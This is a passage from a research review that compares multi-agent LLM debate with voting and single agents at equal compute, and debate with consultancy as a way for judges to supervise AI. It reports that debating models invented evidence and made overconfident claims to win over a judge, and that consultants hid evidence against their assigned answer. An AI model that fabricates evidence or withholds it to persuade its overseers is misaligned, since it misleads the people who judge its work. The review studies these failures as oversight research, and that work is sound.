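Wunderlich and colleagues reported the most favourable results for multi-agent methods among the recent equal-computation studies. In their MMLU-Pro experiment with Llama 3.1 70B, they let each method use up to about twenty times the processing time of a single answer. A single answer scored 64.3%. Mixture-of-agents, with four layers of five model copies each, reached 71.4%, against 70.0% for the best debate and 68.7% for the best vote. Asking a single agent to criticise and revise its own answer took more computation than a single answer and scored lower.

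They tested the vote with up to about twenty samples, and its accuracy levelled off at around ten. This is a strength of their design, because too few samples can't explain the result, as they could if a debate were compared with a single answer. The ranking of the methods also held up reasonably well on a second benchmark, BBH, and with the 8-billion-parameter version of the model. Like Ferreira and colleagues, they found that two rounds were enough. They recommend the vote for budgets of up to three times the computation needed for one answer.

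The gaps are small for a test of 1,000 questions, where each score is uncertain by about three points either way. If two methods disagree on a fifth of the questions, confirming mixture-of-agents' lead of 2.7 points would take about 2,100 questions, and confirming debate's smaller lead would take several times as many. The multi-agent methods also had more configurations, which gave them more chances of a lucky high score. The result is moderate evidence that mixture-of-agents can beat a vote with a 70-billion-parameter model, and weak evidence that debate can.

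This result is hard to reconcile with Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's on the same benchmark, where mixture-of-agents lost by 7.2 points. That experiment used a much smaller model and two layers instead of four, and matched tokens instead of time. Any of these differences might explain the discrepancy.

Huang and Caragea (2025) report in *MADIAVE* that debate won on the practical task of inferring a product's unstated features, such as the neckline of a dress, from its picture and title. They tested 1,610 products in five categories. Two copies of GPT-4o debated for five rounds, making ten calls, and were compared with a majority vote over ten independent answers. The debate scored 87.91%, the vote 86.69% and a single answer 85.68%.

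They matched calls and not tokens, which tends to favour debate, and argue that matching tokens would be difficult and could mislead.

A bigger problem is that the 87.91% figure conflicts with another table in the same paper, which lists two-agent results by number of rounds and gives 86.83% for the five-round debate. The higher figure matches the result of taking each product category's best score from any number of rounds. For example, the clothing score comes from the five-round debate and the footwear score from the two-round one. The best number of rounds for each category can't be known before seeing the answers, and the vote's score was not selected this way.

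| GPT-4o arm | Calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 85.68% |
| Vote over ten answers | 10 | 86.69% |
| Two agents, two rounds | 4 | 87.42% |
| Two agents, three rounds | 6 | 87.39% |
| Two agents, four rounds | 8 | 86.90% |
| Two agents, five rounds | 10 | 86.83% |
| Five agents, two rounds | 10 | 86.15% |

At ten calls, the two-agent debate leads the vote by 0.14 percentage points, or about two products out of 1,610. Weighting the debate's five category scores by the number of products in each gives 87.2%, not the printed 86.83%, so one of the printed numbers is probably wrong, and the lead could be as large as half a point. The five-agent debate, also at ten calls, scores below the vote.

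The short debates are better evidence for debate than the headline figure. After exchanging answers once, two agents scored 87.42% with four calls, 0.7 points above a vote that used ten. That lead is only about twelve products, too few to be sure of in a test of this size. If the lead is real, extra calls can't explain it. An easy check would be to rerun the two-round debate on new products and compare it with votes over four and ten samples, with the tokens logged. Huang and Caragea tested five other models, but ran the vote only for GPT-4o.

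### When each agent holds part of the evidence

In all of these experiments the agents start with the same information, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also built a task that gives them different information. Five agents have to choose among four candidates. They all know four criteria that favour the wrong candidate. Another six criteria favour the right one, but each agent sees only two of them. The agents can find the answer if they pool what they know.

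The debate scored 18.2% on 200 questions. A vote over 30 independent answers, each from an agent with a partial view, scored 1.0% with nearly the same number of tokens. This is the one clear case in which debate beat a vote that used a similar number of tokens.

The placebo debate scored 24.8%, about the same as random guessing (25%). One agent with all the evidence scored 92.5%, using 777 tokens against the debate's 23,604. The debaters mostly failed to pool their information; every agent mentioned all of its private criteria in only 6% of the questions. About 79% of the opening answers named the wrong candidate, and an agent changed that answer only 4.4% of the time when the other four agents agreed with it. When the same agent read irrelevant messages instead, it abandoned the wrong candidate 63% of the time, which explains how the placebo could beat real debate.

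The vote did badly because nearly every agent leaned toward the same wrong answer. So debate can beat a vote when the evidence is divided among the agents, even with a small model that is bad at sharing it. Giving all the evidence to one agent is the better choice when that is possible.

### Nine studies on one scale

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also recalculated the results of nine published studies, including those of Tran and Kiela, Wunderlich and colleagues, Smit and colleagues, and Choi and colleagues. The nine studies contain 516 multi-agent configurations, not all of them debates. Five of the studies compared the same multi-agent systems with both a single answer and a method that uses several samples, such as voting. The multi-agent system beat the single answer in 123 of those comparisons, but in 53 of them its lead disappeared against the multi-sample method. Many of those 53 leads were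 small enough to be noise.

Across all comparisons with a sampled or resource-matched baseline, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average. Their average was below the baseline in eight of the nine studies. The exception was the study by Wunderlich and colleagues, where they scored 2.0 points higher on average.

Kim, Gu and colleagues' *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a 2025 preprint, is one of the eight. The audit took 18 comparisons from it, in which agents used tools to fix software bugs or do command-line tasks. A single agent and a team with a central coordinator were allowed the same number of steps. The team scored 4.2 points lower on average and was ahead in five of the 18. The agents divided up the work instead of debating, so the result is more relevant to multi-agent systems in general than to debate. Bertalanic and Fortuna's *The Cost of Consensus*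 is not among the nine, but it is closer to the question. They compared debate between identical agents with agents revising their own answers in isolation, and concluded that working in isolation was better.

Whether debate wins on average can depend on which settings are included. In Tran and Kiela's experiment, debate led the single agent by 8.0 points at a cap of 100 tokens and trailed by 0.6 to 3.0 points at each of the five larger caps. Averaged over all six caps, debate led by about 0.2 points. Without the 100-token cap, at which no system reasons usefully, it trailed by an average of 1.4 points.

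Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also fitted a statistical model to estimate what another similar study might find. For a baseline that scores 50%, the model's 95% range for multi-agent systems runs from about 13 points below the baseline to 3 points above it, so a new study could plausibly find a small multi-agent gain. Six of the nine studies set out to question multi-agent gains, so this range reflects mostly sceptical papers rather than the whole field.

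## Why do equal-budget studies disagree?

Some results of the equal-budget studies conflict. Tran and Kiela found that one agent thinking at length matched or beat debate at nearly every budget above 100 tokens. In a similar comparison by Nguyen and colleagues on two models with 7 billion parameters, the debating groups won all four tests, by 0.2 to 9.9 points. Mixture-of-agents beat a vote on MMLU-Pro in one study and lost to it in another. Tran and Kiela's theory of when extra agents should help is about information, while Nguyen and colleagues' is about room to think.

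### The information argument

Let *Y* be the correct answer to a question; *C*, everything in a single agent's context, including its reasoning so far; and *M*, the messages that agents in a multi-agent system send each other. Tran and Kiela's argument has three steps.

1. The agents write *M* from *C*. Beyond what *C* contains, the messages hold only chance variation, which has nothing to do with the right answer. In the notation of information theory, *Y* ↔ *C* ↔ *M*.
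2. A standard result, the data processing inequality, then applies: *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*). Here *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Rewriting a text cannot add information about the answer.
3. Take the best possible method of guessing the answer from *M*. Someone who has *C* can write the same messages the agents would have written and then apply the same method. The lowest possible error rate from *C* is therefore no higher than the lowest possible error rate from *M*.

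Suppose a source text points to the right one of two answers 90% of the time. An agent reads it and reports that answer 90% of the time and the other answer 10% of the time. Someone who sees only the agent's message is right when both steps succeed or both fail, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Someone who reads the source text is right 90% of the time.

If all the agents work from the same material, no exchange between them can beat the best possible use of that material. When a debate beats a single agent, the debating agents have used the material better, but a single agent could in principle have used it equally well.

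### Ideal readers and real models

The best possible reader in this proof is the best rule that could exist for turning *C* into an answer, with no limit on knowledge or calculation, rather than a language model. A maths problem determines its own answer, so this reader always gets it right. For such questions, the inequality therefore rules out only a debate with better than perfect accuracy, and leaves open whether debate can beat a single language model.

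A model's own chain of thought can improve its answers, even though the model writes it from the prompt and so adds no information about the answer that the prompt lacked. An ideal reader could skip this reasoning, but real models can't. On the curve that Nguyen and colleagues fitted for Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school maths, accuracy rises from below 1% with a 128-token limit to 87.4% with ample tokens. Rereading can help too. Falcon3-7B scored 48.3% on MMLU-Pro, and revising its own draft answers raised that by up to 6.7 points, depending on the setting. If a model's own text can help it this much, text from another agent might help as well.

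The proof doesn't include a token budget either. Its guarantee for the single agent is the same whether the debate uses as many tokens as the agent or a hundred times as many, so it can't explain why debate's lead so often shrinks when the budgets are equal.

The data processing inequality doesn't imply that debaters lose information. In Du and colleagues' procedure, every agent keeps the question in its prompt and also reads the other agents' messages. The question and messages together carry as much information about the answer as the question alone, so the inequality predicts that an ideal reader would do equally well with or without the messages. An agent can lose information when it has to rely on someone else's summary.

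Tran and Kiela's sequential system can lose correct answers because each worker passes its results to the next. In their error analysis of Gemini 2.5 Flash, only the single agent was right on 124 questions. On 23 of these, the correct answer appeared in the sequential system's visible thoughts but not in its final answer. A single chain of reasoning can also lose an answer, as the single agent's did on nine other questions.

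### Damaging the context

Tran and Kiela recognise that real models don't use their context perfectly. They model this by having the single agent read a damaged copy of the context, *C′*. The inequality still guarantees that *C* carries at least as much information as the messages, but not that *C′* does. If the damage is bad enough, a multi-agent system could outperform the single agent.

They tested this with Qwen3-30B on MuSiQue, with a cap of 1,000 thinking tokens. With the text intact, the single agent scored 26.0% and the sequential system 22.9%. They then damaged the text in four ways: deleting tokens at random, replacing tokens with a mask symbol, replacing tokens with random other tokens, or adding sentences that were on topic but irrelevant. For masking and random replacement, mild damage affected 30% of the tokens and heavy damage 70%.

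| Type of damage | Mild | Moderate | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask symbols | Single agent ahead | About level | Sequential system ahead |
| Random replacements | Single agent ahead | Gap narrows | Sequential system clearly ahead |
| Deletion | Single agent ahead | About level | Single agent slightly ahead |
| Irrelevant sentences | Single agent ahead | Single agent ahead | Single agent ahead |

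Tran and Kiela conclude that working in several steps helps when a single chain of reasoning can't easily tell relevant text from misleading text. The result fits their prediction but doesn't test the mechanism in their theory, which compares a single agent that has a damaged context with messages written from the intact one. In the experiment, the damage came before either system started work, so both read the same damaged text. The inequality applies to that text too, and an ideal reader would still have matched the sequential system. The experiment does show that Qwen3-30B made poorer use of badly corrupted text when working alone than when working in steps.

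Users rarely give a model text with 70% of its tokens replaced at random. Adding irrelevant sentences is the most realistic of the four kinds of damage, and the single agent stayed ahead throughout that test, though by less than with clean text. The experiment used only one model and one benchmark and did not test debate, so it is fairly weak evidence that debate would help with long or messy documents.

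### How many agents fit in one window?

Nguyen and colleagues' theory drops the ideal reader and starts from a model with limited space. As before, the room left to think in a window of *W* tokens is

*g* = *W* − *q* − (*n* − 1)*m* − *c*

so each new agent takes *m* tokens, the length of one message, from every other agent. The theory then looks up the accuracy *a* of one agent on the curve measured for that amount of room, and calculates its edge over the most common wrong answer:

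edge = *a* − (1 − *a*)*w*

where *w* is the share of wrong answers that fall on that one mistake. Because copies of a model fail together, the theory counts effective votes instead of actual ones:

score = edge × √(effective votes)

The score isn't an accuracy. It ranks group sizes, because a higher score makes the right answer likelier to win the vote.

The table shows this calculation for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K with a 2,000-token window. The question takes 128 tokens, each message 320 and the overhead 64. The correlation between errors is 0.35 and *w* is 0.4, close to the values Nguyen and colleagues measured. The last column gives the score for the same number of independent votes, with no messages to read.

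| Agents | Room to think | Accuracy of each agent | Edge | Effective votes | Score | Score without messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,808 | 87.4% | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1,488 | 87.4% | 0.82 | 1.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1,168 | 87.4% | 0.82 | 1.76 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 848 | 87.4% | 0.82 | 1.95 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 528 | 86.8% | 0.82 | 2.08 | 1.18 | 1.19 |
| 6 | 208 | 16.8% | −0.16 | 2.18 | −0.24 | 1.22 |

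Up to five agents, adding another barely hurts the individual answers, because each agent still has more tokens than it needs, and the extra vote raises the score. With six agents, each gets only 208 tokens, fewer than the 264 in the median solution. Only one answer in six is then right, and the most common wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one, so adding more votes makes the group more likely to be wrong.

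Without messages, the score rises slowly towards a ceiling of about 1.39. So, in the theory, debate can beat a plain vote only if reading other answers makes each agent better than it could be alone. With five agents, reading would have to raise an agent's best possible accuracy by only about 0.6 points to make up for the room it takes up. With six, the required gain is more than 100 points, which is impossible.

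Nguyen and colleagues directly measured the benefit of reading another copy's first answer. They gave agents up to 2,048 tokens and compared second answers written with and without seeing it.

| Model | Benchmark | Without another answer | After reading one | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 86.7% | 84.7% | −2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Pro | 49.8% | 46.0% | −3.8 |
| Falcon3-7B | GSM8K | 80.6% | 82.9% | +2.3 |
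| Falcon3-7B | MMLU-Pro | 46.1% | 50.2% | +4.1 |

Reading helped Falcon3 and hurt Qwen2.5 on both benchmarks, so two research teams could run the same debate on the same questions and reach opposite conclusions about whether reading helps because they chose different 7-billion-parameter models.

The theory worked well for choosing a group size on held-out questions. Its choices scored 1.4 points below the best possible size on average, compared with 4.1 points below for always using one agent and 26.8 for always using the largest group. It failed badly for Gemma-3-12B on CommonsenseQA, where no group beat the single agent and the theory predicted the right winner in only 24% of cases.

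The theory slightly underestimates debate because it deducts the space for messages even from the agents' first answers, when there is nothing to read yet. The five models in the tests typically solved a problem in a few hundred tokens. Nguyen and colleagues expect the overall pattern to hold for models that reason for thousands of tokens, but not the particular group sizes.

### What an extra debater costs

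The studies differ in what they hold equal, and so in who pays for another debater.

| Study | What it holds equal | Cost of one more debater |
|---|---|---|
| Tran and Kiela | A cap on total thinking tokens | A smaller share of the cap for every agent |
| Nguyen and colleagues | The window of each agent | One more message in every other agent's window |
| Ferreira and colleagues | The number of calls | Three more samples for the vote |
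| Sajjadi Mohammadabadi | Total tokens | More samples for the vote, to match all the reading and writing |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | Estimated processing time | More time for the vote to use |

Under the rules of Tran and Kiela or Nguyen and colleagues, adding debaters directly weakens each one, so debate does very badly when the budget is small. The other three designs leave each debater unchanged and give the vote more samples instead. Once the vote's accuracy has levelled off, extra samples add very little, so debate has a better chance of a tie or a small win.

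Nguyen and colleagues use this difference to explain Wunderlich and colleagues' favourable result. In that study, reading did not use up thinking room, so *m* is zero in the theory. Separate room can't be the full explanation, though. Ferreira and colleagues' debaters also had enough space after their windows were enlarged, but this only removed debate's handicap and brought it level with the vote.

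Large context windows don't always remove the handicap. In Ferreira and colleagues' GPQA runs, three reasoning models could each use up to 40,960 thinking tokens per turn. By the third round, their prompts had grown to between 100,000 and 112,000 tokens. That left 19,000 to 31,000 tokens in the 131,072-token window, less than their thinking allowance.

A mismatch between allowed and actual length explains much of Tran and Kiela's direct conflict with Nguyen and colleagues over a single long chain of reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues gave their single agent the same budget as debate, up to 8,192 tokens, but its answers stopped after about 275 tokens on GSM8K and 540 on MMLU-Pro. Debate won because it made several attempts, and a vote without any messages gained the same advantage. Tran and Kiela's models write longer chains, which make better use of a single agent's budget. Repeated attempts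 also help less on their questions, for reasons related to missing facts.

### Copies or different models

The information argument is weakest when the agents are different models. It assumes an ideal reader who already knows everything any model could contribute, but a real model can get facts it lacks from another model's message. Different models also tend to make different mistakes.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, estimated the potential gain from debate. They had pairs of models look for errors in another model's answers, then calculated how each pair would do if it reached the right verdict whenever either member did. The pairs would have made 18% to 77% fewer mistakes than their better member. This is an upper limit, since no real procedure can always identify which member is right, but it leaves a lot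 of room for debate to help.

Ferreira and colleagues found that mixed teams do use some of that room. When the majority was wrong after the first round, debate overturned it 63.7% of the time in mixed teams and 42.9% in teams of identical copies. This is the best evidence in their study that different models correct one another, but part of the gap may come from the kind of mistake. When two weak models outvote a strong one, the team already has a good argument to consider, whereas when copies of one model agree on a wrong answer, the model probably can't solve the question.

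Mixed teams still scored about one point lower on average than a vote among the same models. A high repair rate doesn't guarantee a high score, because debate can also overturn correct majorities. In Ferreira and colleagues' test of ten mixed teams, the first-round vote was wrong on 15.4% of the questions. A repair rate of 63.7% would add 9.8 points, but the score rose by only 2.8 points after three rounds. If that repair rate held for these teams, debate lost roughly seven points by overturning correct majorities. The true loss is probably smaller, since the repair rate comes from a larger set of teams and a group can be wrong without having a wrong majority.

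An experimenter can also weight each model's vote by its accuracy when working alone. When Ferreira and colleagues did this, the vote's lead over three-model debates grew from 1.04 to 1.35 points. The weights came from the same questions as the scores, which could inflate the lead, but they gave the same lead on a new set of questions.

Varying the temperature, a simple way to make copies of one model less alike, lowered voting scores by 0.1 to 0.4 points, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Of the kinds of variety that Ferreira and colleagues tried, only using different models helped, and voting benefited at least as much as debate did.

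### Weak and strong models

Tran and Kiela cite Kim and colleagues' study of agent systems for the claim that teams help weaker models most, and that the benefit shrinks or reverses as the base model improves. Ferreira and colleagues' results seem to show the opposite pattern. Teams of three strong models scored 0.4 points higher when debating than when voting, a small but statistically significant difference. Debate scored 1.2 points lower than voting for teams of three middling models, and 2.9 points lower for teams of one middling and two weak models.

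These findings are compatible because they use different baselines. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the weakest models in Ferreira and colleagues' pool, scored 46% on GSM8K with one answer, 78% after debate and 85% with a vote over nine answers. Gemma-4-26B, one of the strongest, scored 98%, 97% and 98%. Compared with a single answer, debate scored 32 points higher with the weak model and one point lower with the strong one. Compared with a vote, it scored seven points lower with the weak model and one point lower with the strong one. So a study that compares debate with a single answer will tend to find that debate suits weak models, while one that compares it with a vote may find that it suits strong models.

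The result for strong models is partly a ceiling effect. When every method scores above 93%, neither debate nor a single agent can beat the other by much.

Nguyen and colleagues' data show the same general pattern when debate is compared with a single agent. With their most accurate model, Gemma-3-12B, one agent did at least as well as the debating group in 130 of 196 settings, compared with 75 for the much weaker Llama-3.2-3B. The pattern isn't smooth, though, since the count was even lower, at 63, for Gemma-2-9B, a model of middling accuracy.

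These studies don't show how debate compares with single-agent answers for today's strongest models. Ferreira and colleagues tested small models, and Tran and Kiela's best-performing debaters, which were also their most capable, were from 2025. Testing current models would require much harder questions and a vote as a baseline.

### Different kinds of question

Debate does better on some tasks than others. Grouping Nguyen and colleagues' 980 settings by benchmark gives the number of settings on each benchmark in which debate scored higher than the vote.

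| Benchmark | Settings in which debate scored higher |
|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 35 of 245 |
| MMLU-Pro (hard academic multiple choice) | 19 of 245 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 10 of 245 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1 of 245 |

Most of these leads are too small to be statistically significant, but Ferreira and colleagues' results point the same way. Among their four tasks with fixed answers, debate did worst on everyday knowledge, where it trailed a nine-sample vote by 2.3 points. One possible reason is that agents can check a mathematical step, which gives them grounds for changing their minds. They have much less to check in a claim about where people usually keep their umbrellas, so they may follow the most confident answer.

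Harder questions alone don't put debate ahead of voting. Across the 23 models, the vote beat debate by 2.0 points on MMLU-Pro, while the two were almost level on the easier MMLU. Cut-off responses probably affected the runs of three Qwen3.5 models, for which a vote over nine answers scored 8 to 11 points below a single answer. Without these models, the vote's lead grows to about 2.8 points.

Questions that depend on recalled facts limit every method. In Tran and Kiela's error analysis of Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue, both systems were wrong on 714 of 1,175 questions, and the correct answer appeared in either system's visible thoughts in only about 3% of those cases. A vote or debate can't pick an answer that no agent proposes. Extra attempts help far more on GSM8K, where a model that fails once will often succeed on the next try. This helps explain why Nguyen and colleagues' groups beat a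 single chain by so much there.

On questions where both methods could find the answer, the sequential system considered about ten people, places or other named things for each, roughly twice as many as the single agent. When only the sequential system was right, it had usually explored an option that the single agent missed. It had often drifted away from the question when only the single agent was right. The wider search would therefore help on a benchmark full of obscure alternatives but hurt on one with strict conditions.

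### Agents that abandon right answers

The result of a debate also depends on what the agents do when they disagree. In Ferreira and colleagues' debates, agents who changed their answers mostly improved them, but in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, agents often converged on a wrong answer.

Chen and colleagues found that the outcome depends on how similar the agents are in ability. In their consensus debates, two models discuss whether an answer contains an error and try to agree. This worked well when the models were about equally good. When one was much better, the pair performed close to the average of the two, because the stronger model gave up correct judgements to reach agreement. Nguyen and colleagues cite Nilayam and colleagues (2026) as finding that groups of different models make fewer harmful revisions than groups of copies of one model. Both findings could be true if it helps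 for models to make different mistakes but have fairly similar ability.

Chen and colleagues also tested competitive debate, in which the models have to defend opposite verdicts. On four of six pairs, it scored 14 to 45 points lower than the stronger model working alone. The debaters invented evidence and made overconfident claims to win over the judge, which was usually one of the two debating models. The size of the loss depends partly on the scoring metric, F2, which gives more weight to catching errors than to avoiding false alarms. If half the answers contained errors, a system that flagged every answer would have an F2 score of 83%. The score therefore suffers heavily when a debater talks the judge out of flagging errors.

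Chen and colleagues argue that the agents' incentives are wrong. Messages help a judge only if they add information to what the judge already has. Competing debaters want to win whether or not they are right, so a debate can settle into a state where the messages give the judge no useful information about the answer. Debaters who want to agree hide disagreements that would have helped the judge. Chen and colleagues propose a collaborative debate instead, in which each agent adds missing evidence and concedes the other's good points.

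Chen and colleagues prove that the collaborative version does at least as well as the other two, but this result depends largely on their definitions. The proof uses the worst stable outcome for the judge in competitive debate, but the best one in the other two versions, including the collaborative one. Competitive debate also has good outcomes, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss Khan and colleagues' experiments. The proof also assumes that collaborative agents have the goal of informing the judge, whereas in practice they are only prompted to do so.

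In experiments on six pairs of different models, Chen and colleagues report that collaborative debate beat both other kinds of debate, as well as self-consistency and voting by a single model at the same token budget. In an initial comparison of three pairs, it scored highest on two and roughly equalled the stronger single model on the third. They designed and tuned the method themselves, so an independent test would carry more weight. That test should include a vote between the two models as well as votes by each one, since Ferreira and colleagues found that voting between models captures most of the benefit of using different models.

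## Is hearing both sides an unfair advantage or the point of debate?

In judged debate, the usual single-agent arm is a consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer before the judge. Even if the consultancy is as long as the debate, the judge hears the case for only that answer and learns about the other only by asking the right questions. A fair comparison may have to remove this difference as well as any difference in length.

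In one debate from *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), two debaters disagree about why a family in a short story is travelling together. One says they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and quotes a character who looks forward to having lots of babies there. The other says they want to make money, and quotes the grandfather on the hundred million dollars he has made. Either quotation looks fairly convincing alone, but a judge who reads both can see that at least one debater is reading too much into the text.

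### What should the single-agent arm get?

On one view, a debate is defined by opponents answering each other. To test whether this exchange helps, an experimenter has to give the other arm everything else, including the case for both answers. One model can write the two cases in separate calls. If the judge does just as well with those two essays, the developer can drop the exchange. Comparing a debate with a single consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer, doesn't isolate the effect of the exchange, because the debate judge also sees the case for the other answer.

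The opposite view is that debate exists to produce the second side. A judge who knows less than the AI can't tell what the AI left out, and an AI that wants to persuade has no reason to mention it, but an opponent does. If an experimenter gives the opponent's case to the single-agent arm, that arm already includes part of a debate, and the experiment measures only what the rest of the debate adds.

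Khan and colleagues have evidence that hearing both sides is the point of debate. They read every transcript in which their human judges chose the wrong answer, which happened in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. Judges often asked for contrary evidence, but when they got none, they couldn't tell whether the consultant was honest and had none or was dishonest and hiding it.

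Still, this shows only that the judge needs the other side's evidence, not that the two sides have to talk to each other. An arm with two independent consultancies, one for each answer, can test whether they do. The table lists this arm with the others, in order of what the judge gets to read.

| Arm | What the judge reads | What the gap from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judge | The question and two options | Nothing above it; the score reflects guesswork and background knowledge |
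| One consultancy | One advocate's case, for the wrong answer half the time | What a single advocate adds, or costs |
| Two independent consultancies | A case for each answer, by advocates who never see each other's work | The value of hearing the other side |
| Debate | A case for each answer, by opponents who can reply | The value of the exchange |
| Judge with the full source | The whole text | What the advocates failed to bring out |

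### Two advocates who never meet

Arnesen and colleagues ran this control on 433 hard questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to win debates. Each debater gave an opening speech without seeing the opponent's, then a second speech after reading both openings. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had fine-tuned on verdicts from human judges.

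For comparison, they trained the same base model to persuade the judge without an opponent and tested it in three ways. In single consultancy, the judge reads two speeches for one answer. In ensembled consultancy, the judge scores a consultancy for each answer separately, and a program averages the scores. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together and gives one verdict. Neither consultant sees the other's speeches.

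Averaging the judge's confidence across the two consultants helps when the judge is too trusting. Suppose the judge is 90% confident in the right answer after hearing the consultant who argues for it, and 60% confident in the wrong answer after hearing the other consultant. The average confidence in the right answer is (90 + 40)/2 = 65%, so the combined verdict is right even though the second verdict was wrong.

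A double consultancy has four speeches, as many as the debate, so the judge no longer reads twice as many speeches in one arm as in the other, though their lengths can still differ. The table gives the judge's accuracy, averaged over versions of the models from different stages of training. Arnesen and colleagues also split the questions by whether an early version of the debater, allowed to choose its own side, picked the right answer. They call the 66% it got right the easy questions.

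| Arm | All questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beats single consultancy by nine points, and using two consultants who never interact is enough to gain seven of them. About four of those seven points come from having a case for each answer, and about three from reading the cases side by side.

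That leaves a two-point gain that the exchange might explain, and even that may have another cause. The consultants trained alone and the debaters trained against an opponent, so the two groups also learned different things. In a further test, judges were as accurate after one-turn debates as after two-turn debates. Neither side in a one-turn debate has seen the other's speech, so it is a double consultancy by models trained as debaters. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that refutation doesn't yet seem to affect the judge's decisions.

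A two-point gap is also hard to establish with 433 questions. Even if the two arms disagreed on only a tenth of the questions, an experimenter would need about 1,950 to detect it reliably. Averaging over several versions of the models reduces some of the noise, but not the noise from the choice of questions, because every version faced the same ones. The results by difficulty are more interesting. Debate beat double consultancy by 0.3 points on easy questions and 3.7 on hard ones, where people want help with supervision. But with only about 150 hard questions, this result is a reason for further study rather than a firm finding.

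The strongest evidence that hearing both sides is the point of debate comes from training. The judge's accuracy rose by four points as the debaters trained, but it did not rise reliably in any of the three kinds of consultancy as the consultants trained. The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the early version. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, though that trend was barely significant, and 98% of the material it quoted in its second speech repeated its first. Debaters' success with the trained judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their success with a judge that had no such training. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so they had apparently learned what worked on one judge.

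Having an opponent may therefore matter more during training, when an advocate learns what to say, than in any one debate. An experiment that only prompts existing models can't detect the benefit during training.

### Adding both cases to a conversation

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tried something similar with 192 people. Each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Everyone could question a chatbot before answering, and knew that it was usually but not always right. The chatbot's answer was correct on three of the four questions. Half the participants first read two arguments written by a language model, one for each option.

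The people who read both arguments ended with 73% accuracy and the others with 69%, but the researchers found no reliable overall benefit. The chatbot alone scored 75%, so both groups would have done at least as well by copying its answers. The people who read both arguments were less inclined to move towards the chatbot's answer. They were also more accurate on the questions it got wrong, though this finding comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers hadn't planned in advance.

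This is an imperfect version of the control because one group read two arguments on top of the same conversation, so it had more text as well as both sides, and there was no debate arm. The result still suggests that a second side is more useful when the adviser is wrong more often. Reading the case against an adviser protects people from the adviser's mistakes, and that protection has few chances to help when the adviser is right three times out of four.

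### Quotes without arguments

If the second side matters because of the information it brings, then removing the arguments and keeping the evidence should do little harm. Khan and colleagues tested this with GPT-4-Turbo as both advocate and judge. The advocates could only quote the story in one version, could only argue without quoting in another, and did both in the standard version.

Accuracy was lowest with arguments alone, in both debates and consultancies, because an advocate for the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was highest with quotes alone, well above quotes and arguments together. So on this task, letting advocates explain their evidence helped the wrong side more than the right one. Khan and colleagues still kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find a debate with arguments more natural to read.

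The human judges' accounts fit this. Of the 16 who filled in a feedback form, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations when deciding. In 67% of the debates that led a human judge to the wrong answer, the debater defending the right answer chose its quotations poorly.

Two records can be the same length while one contains far more checked evidence, so a judge who reads more words of argument isn't necessarily better informed. Matching the number of quoted words would be a useful extra control. The result may not apply far beyond reading comprehension, where the story contains passages that settle a question and a program can confirm that a quotation is real. A dispute about a proof has no such passages to quote.

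The test also suggests a tougher single-agent arm, in which one neutral agent picks the passages most relevant to both answers. Someone who values debate for drawing out evidence would object that nothing makes a neutral agent search hard for inconvenient passages, or keeps it neutral when it has a preference. That objection is fair for future systems that might deceive their supervisors, but for present models it is a guess that would be easy to test.

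### How much of the gap does debate close?

Raw accuracy makes debate hard to compare across tasks. A rise from 48% to 76% looks much better than a rise from 85% to 90%, but on the second task the judge had less to gain. Khan and colleagues therefore also report the share of the gap to a fully informed judge that each method recovers, a measure that Burns and colleagues had used in other work on supervising strong models:

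gap recovered = (accuracy with the method − accuracy of the unaided judge) / (accuracy with the full text − accuracy of the unaided judge)

In the main test, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the unaided judge scored 48%, the judge with the debate 75.6% and the judge with the whole story 92.5%. Debate therefore closed 27.6 of the 44.5 points between the unaided judge and the judge with the whole story, or 62%. The reported share on a larger set of 400 questions was about 60%. Consultancy scored 54% in the main test and closed only about 13% of the gap. Consultancy's share shrank with more capable judges, because they gained more from the full story and hardly more from a consultant.

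For human judges, the answer depends on how well people with access to the stories would have done on the same questions, which nobody measured in the experiment. The judges scored 60% unaided and 88% with a debate. Other people with access to the stories had scored 89% on hard questions from the same dataset. If that is the ceiling, debate closes 97% of the gap between it and the unaided score. Khan and colleagues treat 89% as a lower bound because they kept only the questions that every annotator got right when given unlimited time. With a ceiling of 100%, debate closes 70% of the gap.

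The measure also needs a source text to define the fully informed judge. Only three of the nine tasks in Kenton and colleagues have one. On those three, every judge model did better with the article than with a debate about it. On maths or logic questions, the judge already has all the information the debaters have, so the formula has no natural upper reference score.

Even where the gap recovered is a workable measure, debate's score includes everything the judge gained from hearing a second side. To find how much of the score comes from the exchange between the debaters, an experimenter has to calculate the same measure for two independent consultancies and subtract it from debate's score.

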